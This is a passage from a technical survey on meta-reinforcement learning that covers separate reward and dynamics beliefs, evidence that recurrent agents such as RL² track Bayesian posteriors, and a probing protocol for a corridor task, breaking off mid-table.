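Reward and dynamics can also be separated in a network's weights. *Decoupling Dynamics and Reward for Transfer Learning* (Zhang, Satija and Pineau, 2018) describes an agent with a dynamics module and a reward module. The dynamics module learns a compact representation of the state from random movements, by predicting both the next state and the action that connected two states. The reward module learns to act using that representation. When only the reward changes, the agent keeps the dynamics module and retrains the reward module.

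The benefit was large on the simulated ant. Zhang and colleagues reversed the reward so that the ant had to run backward, and reported scores on the original scale, so lower was better. Their agent scored −908, while A3C, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, scored −11.8 after continuing to train from the original task. When they instead made the ant's body denser and its joints stiffer, higher scores were better again, and their agent scored 793 to A3C's 50.

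However, the agent learns about each change by training again rather than by inferring hidden parameters within a task. The name "reward module" is also misleading here, because the module contains the policy and an estimate of future return, which both depend on the dynamics as well as the reward. The design is useful when an engineer knows which part of the task has changed and can retrain the agent, but less useful when the agent has to identify the change itself.

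AdaRL and FANS-RL, two related methods from 2022, estimate separate hidden change factors for dynamics and reward. They also learn which parts of the state each factor influences. AdaRL estimates the factors from a small amount of data in a new environment, while FANS-RL allows them to drift over time.

### Separation without labels

A stronger KL penalty may encourage the coordinates of a single latent variable to specialize, even without labels. *Dream to Adapt* (Wen, Peng and colleagues, 2023) uses this approach, known as a β-VAE, in an agent called MetaDreamer, multiplying the KL term by 5, a much larger weight than VariBAD's. A strong penalty discourages using more coordinates than necessary and favors coordinates that vary independently. Two further losses pull together the representations of different trajectories from the same task and keep those of different tasks a minimum distance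 apart.

The MetaDreamer paper tested its method on a simulated car that has to merge onto a highway. The tasks varied in the speed of the traffic and in how the car behind responded to the merging car's acceleration. With an ordinary KL term, these factors were mixed, but with the strong penalty, each had its own latent coordinate and the remaining coordinates stayed inactive. The agent could then generate new tasks by changing one coordinate at a time, and it matched PEARL's performance using between a hundredth and a thousandth as much real data.

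Both factors belong to the dynamics, since the experiment did not vary the car's goal. The experiment therefore shows that the method can separate two dynamics parameters, but not that it can separate reward from dynamics. The transition model also contained known physics, such as the relation between speed and position, which may have made the separation easier. Even when the method works, someone has to find out which coordinate represents which factor.

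### Learning about the reward on a simpler body

*Knowledge Reutilization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps complicated dynamics out of task inference. Meng, Wang and colleagues first train an encoder on an agent with very simple physics, either a point that moves by a limited amount or a mass with friction. From the last 48 steps of positions, velocities and rewards, the encoder learns to recognize four kinds of task: moving forward or backward, either to a given position or at a given speed. They then freeze the encoder and reuse it on four robots with different bodies, each with its own separately trained controller.

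The simple body has no legs or joints, so the encoder cannot learn to identify a task from how a particular robot moves its limbs. At the end of each run, the robots' errors in reaching their targets were about 95 to 99.8 percent smaller than those of the comparison agents. Training for all four robots took 38 million steps of experience, compared with 160 million for MELTS, one of the comparison agents.

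This approach separates reward inference from the robot's body, but it does not produce a separate belief about the dynamics. In a new task, the only part that adapts to the dynamics is a small network that predicts how long the robot should pursue each intermediate target. The method also needs task labels during training, and rewards that measure the same kind of progress on every body. Meng and colleagues exclude tasks whose goals depend on a particular robot's joints or grip. In the corridor, such an agent could carry its search strategy over to a different floor, but it could not use the slip rate to judge the 0.5 offer because it would have no estimate of it.

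*Situationally-Aware Dynamics Learning* (Murillo-González and Liu, 2025) concentrates on inferring dynamics. It applies the framework of Perez and colleagues to a ground vehicle on rough terrain and infers the vehicle's hidden situation from state transitions. The method detects when the pattern of transitions changes, for example when the vehicle drives onto a different surface. This matters for robots whose dynamics change during a task, a case that the other designs in this section mostly don't address.

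### Choosing a design

A designer should first check that two separate beliefs can represent the correct posterior. They cannot if hidden states make the reward and dynamics parameters dependent, or if one parameter affects both reward and transitions. In these cases, it is safer to use a joint latent variable, or to add a third one for what reward and dynamics share.

If goals and floors are correlated across the training tasks, the designer must decide whether the agent should learn that correlation. An agent that updates independent beliefs about the goal and the floor ignores it. Its beliefs will be wrong if the correlation also holds in deployment, but right if goals and floors vary independently there.

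If separate beliefs are appropriate, the choice depends mostly on what information is available and how quickly the agent has to act.

| Situation | Reasonable starting point |
|---|---|
| A simulator supplies labels, and the agent will know the labels of new combinations | One encoder per factor, with stored averages |
| The agent has to infer both factors and act quickly | Linear task models with exact updates |
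| The agent has time to plan, and its decisions should be easy to inspect | Separately fitted latent variables with a planner |
| An engineer knows what has changed and can retrain | Separate dynamics and reward modules |

A designer who wants to keep VariBAD's recurrent encoder can use two encoders, each with its own decoder. The dynamics encoder should receive states and actions but no rewards, so that it cannot infer the floor from them. The reward encoder is harder to isolate because it needs the states to link each reward to a location, and those states also reveal every slip. If slips predicted the goal in training, the encoder could learn to infer the goal from them. Crossed tasks remove the incentive to do so, and the designer can also use labels to penalize it directly. The methods of Perez and colleagues and of You and Kurniawati avoid this problem by treating the states as given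 when updating the reward belief.

Whichever design they choose, designers should also train a version with one joint latent variable of the same total size and the same planner or policy algorithm. The ant experiment made this comparison, but its grid was too small for either model to have an advantage on new combinations. A 20 by 20 grid like the cheetah's, with only 10 percent of the combinations in training, would be a much more demanding test. Besides the return, designers should measure how accurately each latent variable predicts its own parameter and how much that variable changes when only the other parameter changes.

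## Do black-box recurrent agents track the posterior over reward?

When an agent has separate latent variables for reward and dynamics, it is obvious where to look for each belief. RL² has only its hidden state, which is trained only to earn reward. There are still theoretical reasons to expect that state to encode a belief, and since 2020 several groups have compared the memory of trained networks with the exact posterior. Nearly all of their tasks hide something about the reward from the agent.

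### Why training for reward should produce a belief

*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) argues that an agent with memory will behave as if it applied Bayes' rule, provided that training fully optimizes its objective. The simplest case in the paper is predicting coin tosses. For each training sequence, a program draws a coin's bias uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and tosses that coin. The network predicts each toss from the earlier ones, without seeing the bias.

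Suppose the first toss is heads. Sequences that begin this way come disproportionately from coins that favor heads, and in two thirds of these sequences the second toss is also heads, which matches the prediction from Bayes' rule. Training sequences with the same beginning always continue in the proportions that the posterior implies, so a network that fits those continuations as well as possible makes the Bayesian prediction without explicitly calculating a posterior. After n heads in t tosses, the predicted probability of heads is (n + 1)/(t + 2).

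The argument also applies to rewards. If an agent maximizes its average return over randomly drawn tasks, then after any history it must choose the Bayes-optimal action, which is the one that does best on average across the tasks that could have produced that history.

To choose the optimal output, the agent must hold a sufficient statistic in memory, a summary of the history that keeps everything relevant to future outputs. For predicting flips of a coin with unknown bias, the numbers of heads and tails are enough. In a two-armed bandit, where each pull of an arm gives a reward of 1 or 0 with an unknown probability, the agent needs the numbers of wins and losses for each arm. If the left arm has two wins and one loss, and the right arm has one loss, their expected rewards under a flat prior are 3/5 and 1/3, regardless of the order of the pulls.

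Ortega and colleagues describe such a memory as a state machine, in which each observation leads from one state to another and each state has an output. With coin tosses, heads then tails leads to the same state as tails then heads. They trained a network of 20 LSTM cells, a common type of recurrent unit, on sequences of ten tosses. The network's memory, plotted along the two directions in which it varied most, formed a lattice much like the one the theory predicts.

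Ortega and colleagues call full optimization "a very strong assumption". They also point out that the objective doesn't require the memory to be minimal. A network may store heads-tails and tails-heads as different states, and training with different random seeds can produce different state machines. A network's behavior on sequences longer than those in training depends on how well it generalizes.

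If an agent is trained on reward, the statistic only has to be sufficient for acting well. The argument therefore gives a reason to expect RL²'s memory to contain a belief about reward, but no general reason to expect it to contain one about dynamics, such as the slip rate in the plain corridor.

### Simulating one agent with another

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested the theory on 14 tasks with known exact solutions. Each episode lasts 20 steps and starts with new hidden parameters. In ten tasks, the network predicts the next observation from a coin, a three-sided die, an exponential distribution or a Gaussian distribution. The other four are two-armed bandits, two with rewards of 0 or 1 and two with Gaussian rewards. The researchers trained ten LSTM agents on each task, with a memory of 64 numbers for the prediction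 tasks and 512 for the bandits.

"Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents" first compared the networks' behavior with that of the exact solution. For prediction tasks, it gave both the same observations and summed the KL divergences between their predictions. For bandit tasks, where several policies can be optimal, it compared expected rewards instead. The optimal player used Gittins indices, which score each arm by combining its likely payoff with the value of learning more about it. After training, the networks' behavior was almost indistinguishable from the optimum on all the tasks, and training runs that began differently produced similar behavior.

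Two agents can behave alike and still store different things, so Mikulik and colleagues also compared the memories, using a method from computer science called state-machine simulation. Machine M simulates machine N if a single map from N's states to M's states meets two conditions:

- Updating N on an observation and then mapping the result gives the same state as mapping first and then updating M.
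- M's output from a mapped state equals N's output from the original state.

If each machine simulates the other, they are computationally equivalent.

Real networks meet these conditions only approximately. The researchers ran the trained network and the exact solution on the same histories. They reduced the network's memory to its two to four main directions of variation, matching the number of values in the exact statistic, and these directions kept between 88 and 97 percent of the variance. They trained a separate small network on 500 episodes to map one agent's states onto the other's, and evaluated it on 500 more. State dissimilarity is the mean squared error of the mapped states. Output dissimilarity is the difference in predictions or expected reward between the original agent acting from its own state and the receiving agent acting from the mapped state.

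| Direction of the map | What low scores indicate | Result after training |
|---|---|---|
| Network's memory to exact statistic | The memory contains the belief | Low state and output dissimilarity |
| Exact statistic to network's memory | The belief determines the memory | Mostly low state dissimilarity, but output dissimilarity often not negligible |

The map from memory to statistic is essentially a probe, although a nonlinear one. The reverse map adds a check that probing cannot provide.

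The reverse map, from the exact statistic to the network's memory, can fail if the network stores the order of events. Suppose it stores heads-tails at −1 along some direction of its memory and tails-heads at +1. A map to the exact statistic can send both points to "one head, one tail" without error. The reverse map receives the same input for both sequences, so its best output is 0, which has a mean squared error of 1. The network may also never have been in a state near 0, and its output there could be wrong. Mikulik and colleagues think the reverse map fails for the trained networks because they retain details of the history that the exact statistic discards.

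Reading an agent's belief requires a map from memory to belief, but for editing the belief, the map from belief to memory matters more. An edit requires a memory state that corresponds to the new belief and from which the network still works.

### Networks that pass without training

In the bandit tasks, networks with random weights often had state dissimilarities as low as those of trained networks. Mikulik and colleagues attribute this to a "reservoir effect". A large random recurrent network tends to map each input history to a different memory state, so that state effectively records the whole history.

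In a two-armed bandit that pays 1 or 0, each step has four possible combinations of arm and payoff, so there are about 1.1 trillion possible histories of 20 steps. These histories produce only 1,771 different sets of win and loss counts for the two arms. If the network's memory keeps the histories distinct, a sufficiently flexible map from memory to belief can count the wins and losses itself. In that case, the map computes the belief rather than the network.

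Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023) examined this effect more closely in *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*. They trained recurrent networks, which take no actions, to predict future reward in tasks from experiments on mice. In two of the tasks, a reward follows an odor after 1.2 to 2.8 seconds, but in one of these no reward arrives on a tenth of trials. After an odor, the correct belief must cover both how much time has passed and whether a reward is coming.

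After training, a linear readout from networks of 50 units explained 61 percent of the variance in this belief in the task with certain rewards and 67 percent in the other task. Before training, it explained 38 and 41 percent. Training therefore improved the readout, but a large part of the belief was readable without it.

Random networks with carefully chosen connection strengths, in which only the readouts were trained, predicted value nearly as well as the fully trained networks. Linear readouts could also recover the beliefs and the hidden states from these random networks.

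The trained and random networks did differ in how their activity changed over time. In the task with missing rewards, the exact belief returns to its resting value about 15 time steps after an odor. The best random networks took about 200 steps to settle after either an odor or a reward. Every fully trained network, like the exact belief, retained information about an odor for longer than about a reward. A high probe score therefore means little unless it is compared with scores from untrained networks, preferably with several kinds of initialization. A tester should also check whether the network's memory changes when the belief should.

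A network can also predict reward accurately without a readable belief. Networks with only two units matched the value predictions of a model that used exact beliefs over 25 states, but a readout recovered much less of the belief from these small networks than from larger ones.

The third task comes closest to inferring a reward parameter. The reward is either 1 or 10 microliters of liquid, and its size is redrawn every five trials without any signal. Beliefs were again easier to read from the network's activity after training. While a trained network waited for the next odor, its activity settled into one of two states, depending on the size of recent rewards. The two states remained distinct for waits as long as those in training, but given enough time without an observation, the activity drifted to the same point whatever the recent rewards had been. A network like this could therefore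 lose its belief about the reward during an unusually long pause, even though the correct belief had not changed.

### What prediction adds

Training the network to predict its observations may produce a less cluttered memory than training it on reward alone. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) compares RL² with an agent that has two decoders, similar to VariBAD's, which predict the next reward and the next observation. Both agents have a recurrent layer of 256 units followed by a bottleneck layer of 4 to 16 units. In the predictive agent, the bottleneck gives the mean and variance of a latent variable, and only the prediction objective trains the encoder. In RL², the bottleneck is an ordinary layer, and reward trains the whole network.

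The comparison covers six classes of task:

- A two-armed bandit with fixed payoff probabilities.
- A switching bandit, in which each arm's payoff probability can change at every step.
- The Tiger problem, in which one door hides a treasure worth 10 and the other a tiger that costs 100. The agent can pay 1 to listen for the tiger, but what it hears is right only 70 or 80 percent of the time.
- A switching Tiger problem, in which the tiger changes doors with probability 0.1 at each step.
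- An oracle bandit, in which one arm reveals which of the others pays best.
- A latent goal cart, which moves along a line toward a hidden goal at −1 or +1.

Both agents came close to the optimal return on most of the tasks. On the oracle bandit and the switching Tiger problem with 70 percent accuracy, only the predictive agent did.

The researchers repeated the simulation test on each layer of both agents, using histories generated by the Bayes-optimal agent. The table gives some of the average state dissimilarities for the bottlenecks, in hundredths.

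| Task | Memory to belief: RL² | Memory to belief: predictive agent | Belief to memory: RL² | Belief to memory: predictive agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-armed bandit | 5.41 | 1.77 | 5.38 | 0.81 |
| Switching bandit, identical arms | 0.19 | 0.21 | 2.38 | 1.09 |
| Tiger, 80% accuracy | 0.08 | 0.31 | 8.04 | 2.92 |
| Switching Tiger, 80% accuracy | 0.04 | 0.10 | 6.27 | 1.78 |
| Oracle bandit | 6.45 | 0.08 | 51.29 | 2.33 |
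| Latent goal cart | 2.35 | 0.24 | 30.51 | 13.16 |

The predictive agent's memory was closer to the exact belief overall, but the reason differs between tasks. In the two Tiger problems, the belief was at least as easy to read from RL²'s bottleneck as from the predictive agent's, so RL² would have been good enough for an observer who only wants to read the belief. RL² did worse only when its memory was computed from the belief, which suggests that its bottleneck also contained other information about the history. That information seems to have had little effect on behavior. When Kuo and colleagues computed RL²'s memory from the exact belief in the switching Tiger problem with 80 percent accuracy, the output dissimilarity was 0.0201, almost the same as the predictive agent's 0.0199.

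The choice of layer also matters. In the two-armed bandit, RL²'s recurrent layer had a memory-to-belief error of 1.19, much lower than the 5.41 in its bottleneck. The bottleneck probably kept what the policy needed to choose an arm and lost some of the exact counts. In the other direction, from belief to memory, the recurrent layers of both RL² and the predictive agent matched poorly. Prediction therefore produced a compact belief in the bottleneck, while the recurrent layer before it still held a more detailed record of the history.

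#### The oracle bandit

This task has eleven arms and lasts six steps. One of the first ten arms gives a reward of 5 and the other nine give 1. The eleventh, the oracle, gives a tenth of the good arm's number, so a reward of 0.3 means that arm 3 is the good one. Pulling the oracle first yields 0.55 on average, compared with 1.4 for pulling one of the other arms at random. But an agent that pulls the oracle and then the good arm five times collects a total of 25.55 on average, ignoring discounting. An agent that instead tries the first ten arms one by one, and stays with the good arm if it finds it, collects 14.4 on average.

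RL² learned to pull the oracle first but didn't consistently use the answer. The predictive agent learned the optimal policy, and its memory-to-belief error was 0.0008, compared with 0.0645 for RL²'s bottleneck.

RL²'s recurrent layer had a much lower average error, 0.51, though this varied widely between training runs. The oracle's answer may therefore have been in memory without reaching the policy in a usable form. It's hard to call this a belief about the good arm, since a random network could also retain a number for six steps.

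Kuo and colleagues attribute the better representations to prediction, but prediction alone was not enough on this task. When they removed the KL term from the predictive agent's objective, its memory-to-belief error rose to 24.4, well above RL²'s. Training the encoder on the reward objective as well brought no consistent improvement. The agent did badly with a bottleneck of one or two units, but making the bottleneck much wider than necessary did no harm.

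#### The latent goal cart

The cart is the most similar of the six to the corridor. The agent observes the cart's position and controls its velocity. The reward at each step is minus the distance to the hidden goal, plus noise. Midway between the two possible goals, the distances are equal, so a reward there gives no information about which goal is the true one. The difference between the distances grows as the cart moves to either side. The exact belief is a single number, the probability that the goal is at +1.

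Both agents approached the optimal return. The goal belief could be read more accurately from the predictive agent, with about a tenth of RL²'s error. Predicting the predictive agent's bottleneck state from the goal belief gave an error of 13.16, which was less than half of RL²'s but far above the predictive agent's errors on the other tasks. So even with one binary reward parameter and added predictions, the bottleneck evidently contained something besides the goal belief. This may include the current position, which the decoders and the policy both need and the goal belief leaves out.

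#### A more reliable signal

Kuo and colleagues also tested whether a better representation helps an agent in an unfamiliar task. They trained agents on the switching Tiger problem with 70 percent accuracy, then tested them at 80 percent without further training. The predictive agent's average return was −15.94, close to the optimum, and RL²'s was −25.56.

Part of this gap probably existed before the change, because RL² had not reached the optimal return at 70 percent. An agent with the same starting performance and a poorer representation would have made a cleaner comparison.

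The high score also doesn't show that the predictive agent inferred the new accuracy. In the simpler problem where the tiger stays put, opening a door breaks even when the probability of treasure behind it is 10/11 (about 0.91). If two sounds agree, that probability is 0.94 at 80 percent accuracy but 0.84 at 70 percent. An agent that still used 70 percent would listen a third time, for a penalty of 1, and then open the right door more often than its belief implied. It could score nearly as well as the optimal agent even though its belief was too uncertain.

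In another test, both agents trained first on oracle bandits where the good arm was always one of the first five, then on bandits where it was one of the other five. The predictive agent learned the second set significantly faster.

### Beliefs that training weakens

Since a random network can retain almost everything, training might improve a network's memory partly by removing things from it. *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst, 2022) measures how the contents of an agent's memory change as it learns. The agents use recurrent Q-learning, in which a network estimates the return of each action from the history. Each agent trains in a single partially observable environment, so this isn't meta-reinforcement learning in the usual sense, but the way the network's hidden state changes over training is relevant to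 RL².

They estimated the mutual information between the network's hidden state and the exact belief, or an approximation where the exact belief was infeasible to compute. Unlike a probe, this measure doesn't require the belief to have a particular form in memory. A second neural network produces the estimate, which is a lower bound on the true value.

In one environment, a T-shaped maze, the first observation indicates whether the treasure is up or down at the far end, and the agent has to remember this as it walks down the corridor. In a maze of length 50, mutual information with the belief can be at most 6.67 bits, and the best agents reached about 6.5. No agent below 5 bits achieved the highest return. Across five types of recurrent cell, return and mutual information rose together during training, with a correlation of 0.82 in this maze and between 0.53 and 0.60 in the other environments.

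In a further experiment, the environment also contained variables unrelated to the reward. These drifted at random, and the agent received noisy observations of them at every step. As training went on, the hidden state carried more information about the belief relevant to control and less about the irrelevant variables. This continued long after the return had reached its maximum.

Training weakened the network's beliefs about irrelevant variables but did not erase them. With four such variables in the maze, the hidden state still carried more information about them than about the maze itself, because four random walks contain much more information to begin with. Decoding a belief from such a network therefore does not show that the network uses it.

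RL² may not lose its slip-rate belief in the plain corridor in the same way, because the slip rate changes how much reward the agent should expect there, even though it never changes the best action. With a discount factor of 0.95 per step and no time limit, the walk from A to a known goal at B is worth about 0.80 at the low slip rate and 0.71 at the high one. As Lambrechts and colleagues note, estimating returns generally requires a richer summary of the history than acting optimally does.

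Many implementations of RL², including the one Kuo and colleagues trained, use the same memory to choose actions and to estimate future return. Training can therefore favor keeping the slip rate in memory because it helps estimate return, even where it doesn't help choose actions. The irrelevant variables in the maze affected neither actions nor returns, so they don't show whether an agent would keep the slip rate. Two RL² agents with identical behavior could differ in whether they keep it because only one also uses its memory to estimate return.

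### Transformers and language models

Studies from 2026 report accurate beliefs in transformers too, and provide more evidence that a correct belief need not lead to a correct action.

*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) examines transformers that gather evidence and act on it over several steps. The posterior log-odds could be read from their internal activity with a normalized error of about 0.02, even though training never used the log-odds as a target. The paper also tests whether the order of the evidence affects the agent, by rearranging a history so that the exact posterior and everything else relevant stay the same. The agent's action probabilities shifted by only 0.014 to 0.016, so any differences the order left in the transformer's memory had little effect on its actions.

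Two of the trained policies, "outcome" and "verifier", had similar errors in their posteriors and updates, yet made opposite decisions in cases where the Bayes-optimal choice differs from a rival rule's. Their decoded beliefs alone would not have revealed this difference. The task also gives the agent the likelihoods (how probable each piece of evidence is under each hypothesis), whereas an RL² agent has to learn them from its training tasks, which adds another source of error in its beliefs.

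*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (2026) found a similar gap between belief and behavior in language models. The researchers trained separate probes to recover the models' policy and their beliefs about features with five possible values each. The models' behavior was closer to the Bayesian ideal only where the policy was easier to decode than the belief. The paper notes that a model can also hesitate for a good reason, when all the options have nearly the same expected utility under a correct belief.

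Changing a network's beliefs can give stronger evidence that it uses them. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) prompted six open-source language models with sequences from 40 hidden Markov models, which are random processes whose states the observer can't see. Linear probes recovered the correct beliefs about the hidden states, with peak scores between 0.83 and 0.99, where 1 is perfect. Altering the part of the network that the probes had identified left the predictions about as good as the original model's, while comparable changes elsewhere made them much worse.

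The result supports the general idea that sequence models form beliefs from context. But it is weaker evidence about RL² than the bandit and cart experiments, because these models had learned to predict text rather than to earn reward.

### What the agents had to infer

There is good evidence that a recurrent agent can learn to track hidden quantities that determine its reward. Whether the same memory would also encode a belief about unknown dynamics depends on what the tasks required the agent to infer.

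| Task | Hidden from the agent | What happens to the transition rule between episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Bandits (Mikulik and colleagues; Kuo and colleagues) | Payoff probabilities or average payoffs | There is none to learn |
| Switching bandit, switching Tiger | Current payoff probabilities or the tiger's door | Stays the same |
| Oracle bandit, latent goal cart | Which arm pays best, or where the goal is | Stays the same |
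| T-shaped maze | Treasure's location, and sometimes the agent's position | Stays the same |
| Odor tasks | Elapsed time, whether a reward is coming, or its size | Stays the same |
| Varying Mountain Hike | Agent's position and the direction it faces | Effect of each move changes with the direction |

A bandit has no changing state, so the agent's actions affect only what it earns and learns. The switching tasks have dynamics, but they don't necessarily test dynamics inference, because the agent can learn their fixed transition rule during training and store it in its weights.

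For example, suppose the tiger in the switching Tiger problem changes sides with probability 0.1 at each step, and the agent is 80 percent sure that it is on the left. One step later, before the agent hears anything new, that probability should be 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. If the tiger switched with probability 0.3 instead, it should be 0.62. An agent that always trained with the lower rate can reach 0.74 without representing any uncertainty about the rate. A test of inference about dynamics would have to vary the rate from one episode to the next.

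Varying Mountain Hike, another environment that Lambrechts and colleagues used, is the closest thing to an exception. The agent walks toward a mountain peak and receives only a noisy measurement of its altitude. It starts each episode facing north, south, east or west, without observing which, and all its moves are relative to that direction. The direction stays fixed and determines what each action does, so it acts much like a dynamics parameter.

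As training improved the agents there, the mutual information between memory and belief rose, and return increased sharply as it went from about 2.5 to 4.5 bits. This measure covers the joint belief about direction and position, so we can't tell from it how much of the rise came from the direction, or whether the two beliefs occupied separate parts of the memory. The altitude function that determines the reward was the same in every episode, so the agent had no reward parameter to infer alongside the direction.

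None of the studies covered here measures a reward posterior and a dynamics posterior in the same recurrent agent. Duan and colleagues tested RL² on random decision processes where both reward and dynamics were unknown, but they reported only its scores. The latent goal cart would be a convenient place to start. Its wheels could be made to slip at a rate that varies independently of the goal and changes the best speed. Because the cart's position is visible, the exact posterior would then be the product of a belief about the goal and a belief about the slip rate. Researchers could compare both beliefs with the agent's hidden state, and with that of an untrained network.

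## Testing whether memory keeps the two beliefs apart

An agent's memory can hold accurate beliefs about the goal and the slip rate without keeping them separate. Changing one belief may also change the other, or the policy may act on something other than these beliefs. The five steps below check a trained agent for both problems. Their methods come from studies of language models and of agents that had less to infer, so the success rates in those studies may not carry over.

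The example is an RL² agent trained on crossed corridor tasks in which both beliefs affect the best action. As before, the chance of a reward is 0.8 at the goal and 0.2 at the other end, and an agent that gets no reward at an end can accept the 0.5 offer to stop. An episode ends after eight steps, or sooner if the agent receives a reward or accepts the offer. Each task runs for four episodes with the same goal and slip rate, so evidence from one episode helps in the next.

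### Step 1: Record memory alongside the correct beliefs

The tester freezes the agent's weights, runs the agent equally often on all four combinations of goal and slip rate, and saves its memory after every step. In an LSTM, the memory includes the hidden state and the cell state. The tester also records the agent's position, the step number, the last action and the last reward. For each history, the tester uses Bayes' rule to compute the correct beliefs about the goal and the slip rate.

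The probes should predict these two beliefs rather than the true goal and slip rate. After one attempted move, even a perfect guesser would name the right slip rate only 65 percent of the time and the right goal half the time. A probe that had to predict them would therefore score badly early in the task, even if the agent's memory were perfect.

Log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), are a better target than the probability p because each observation shifts them by a fixed amount, which makes them easier for a linear probe to fit. Each slip adds 1.39 to the log-odds of the high slip rate, and each successful move subtracts 0.41. Finding a reward at A or nothing at B adds 1.39 to the log-odds of a goal at A, and finding nothing at A or a reward at B subtracts 1.39.

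The agent's own runs cover only the histories its policy tends to produce, so the tester should also force it through random sequences of actions, for which the same calculation gives the correct beliefs. Lambrechts and colleagues found that training increased the information about the belief in their agents' memory even under fully random actions, although the memory held less of this information as the actions became more random. The tester should use each task either to fit the probes or to test them, but not both, because memory can change very little from one step to the next.

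The test also assumes that the correct posterior is a product. When Ehrlich and colleagues hid the outputs of one of two interacting machines from a transformer, the exact belief needed about 22 dimensions instead of 8, and the trained transformers used more dimensions too. An agent that cannot see its own position may likewise need a joint belief, which a tester should not count as a failure.

### Step 2: Fit two probes and compare them with controls

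For each belief, the tester fits a linear probe that predicts the log-odds from memory. The probe's score on held-out tasks is R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions as accurate as always giving the average, and negative for worse ones.

A high probe score means little without controls. One control is to fit probes to an untrained network of the same design, which may retain enough of the history for a probe to decode the belief (the reservoir effect). Another is a probe that receives only the agent's position and last action. This probe may predict the goal belief well, since an agent that has just moved right from the middle probably favors B.

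*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) used a control like this for an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing four boxes onto four targets. For each square, the probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Probes on the recurrent memory far outperformed probes on the raw board, so the network had computed something that a simple probe could not get from the board.

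A flexible probe may also memorize its answers. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to identify each word's part of speech from the activity of ELMo, a language model. As a control, they also trained probes to predict random labels, with each distinct word keeping the same label wherever it appeared. They call the accuracy on parts of speech minus the accuracy on random labels selectivity.

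| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger network gained a tenth of a point on the real labels and over 21 points on the random ones. Shrinking its hidden layer made it more selective with almost no loss in performance. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not reliably make it more selective.

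The control labels for the corridor should account for the agent's position. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes a similar problem, where a state's place in a chain of reasoning helped predict its label. One of its controls shuffled the real labels among states at the same place. Similarly, the tester can shuffle the correct goal beliefs among memories recorded in the same cell at the same step. If the probe scores much higher on the unshuffled beliefs, its score depends on more than where and when the agent was.

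However, selectivity can mislead. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe looked the least selective because it reached 74.48 percent on random labels, but other tests in the paper pointed the opposite way. The paper's explanation is that a representation can contain what a probe needs to learn random labels. A recurrent memory that preserves the exact history could have the same effect. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one label in the control. Giving each corridor cell one random label would have the same flaw, which shuffling within cells avoids, because the correct goal belief can differ between two visits to a cell.

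The fitting method also affects where the probe points. If the directions of memory are uncorrelated, ordinary least squares gives each a weight equal to its covariance with the belief divided by its variance. Suppose one direction has a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5, while another has a variance of 0.000001 and a covariance of 0.0001. Their weights are 0.5 and 100, so the probe points almost entirely along a direction in which memory barely changes. Ridge regression adds a constant to each variance before dividing. With a constant of 0.01, the weights become 0.495 and 0.01.

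Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, tested both methods on a small transformer that tracks a belief over three hidden states. The least-squares probe's squared error was about 40 times lower than the ridge probe's, but edits along its directions had almost no effect on the network's output. Edits along the ridge probe's directions mostly had the effect the theory predicts. The least-squares probe also did better on held-out data, so a standard check would have favored the wrong probe. Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing the ridge constant by the effect of edits, and the tester can make that choice in Step 5.

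### Step 3: Fit each probe in one condition and test it in another

Fitting two probes doesn't show that the two beliefs are separate. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) uses separate probes for an agent's position, whether it has a key, and the state of a door, then multiplies their outputs to get a single belief. The same method could work equally well on a memory that stores every combination of the three jointly.

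In the corridor, the tester can fit the goal probe on histories where the correct slip belief is below 0.3 and test it where that belief is above 0.7, then do the reverse. The tester can check the slip probe the same way, grouping histories by goal belief. The groups should match in position and in the number of visits to each end, because agents on less slippery floors tend to reach the ends sooner.

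One memory that would fail is the single coordinate from the discussion of VariBAD, which is −1 at the high slip rate and −3 at the low one when the goal is at A, and 1 and 3 when the goal is at B. A slip probe fitted with the goal at A maps larger values to a more slippery floor. With the goal at B, larger values mean a less slippery floor, so the probe ranks the two floors in the wrong order. A goal probe fitted at the low slip rate does better, since its output at the high rate has the correct sign but only a third of the correct size.

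A larger memory can hide the problem in Step 2. Suppose the memory stores the slip belief along one direction when the agent favors A and along another when it favors B. A linear probe fitted on all the tasks can add the two directions and score well. A probe fitted only on histories that favor A will miss the second direction and fail on histories that favor B.

*Causal Retention in Interactive Agents* (2026) reports a drop of this kind for a linear probe that read causal relationships from the activations of the language model Qwen2.5-7B. The probe's balanced accuracy was 0.958 in the original condition, 0.847 with the names changed and 0.583 with the delays changed. The activations contained the information in the original condition, but the probe had not learned a form of it that held across conditions.

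The angle between the two probes is a weaker test. *Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models* (2026) reports that language models keep several variables in overlapping, non-orthogonal subspaces, yet each variable remains selectively accessible. Counting dimensions can help when there are many parameter values. With 20 goals and 20 slip rates, a joint belief can vary in 399 dimensions and a factored one in 38. With two of each, the counts are 3 and 2, which would be hard to tell apart in a memory that also tracks position and time.

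### Step 4: Give evidence about only one parameter

The tester now forces the agent through pairs of histories that differ in their evidence about one parameter and are otherwise as similar as possible. Here is a pair for the slip rate, in which both histories start in the middle of the corridor in a new task.

| Actions | Outcome | Final cell | Correct slip belief | Correct goal belief |
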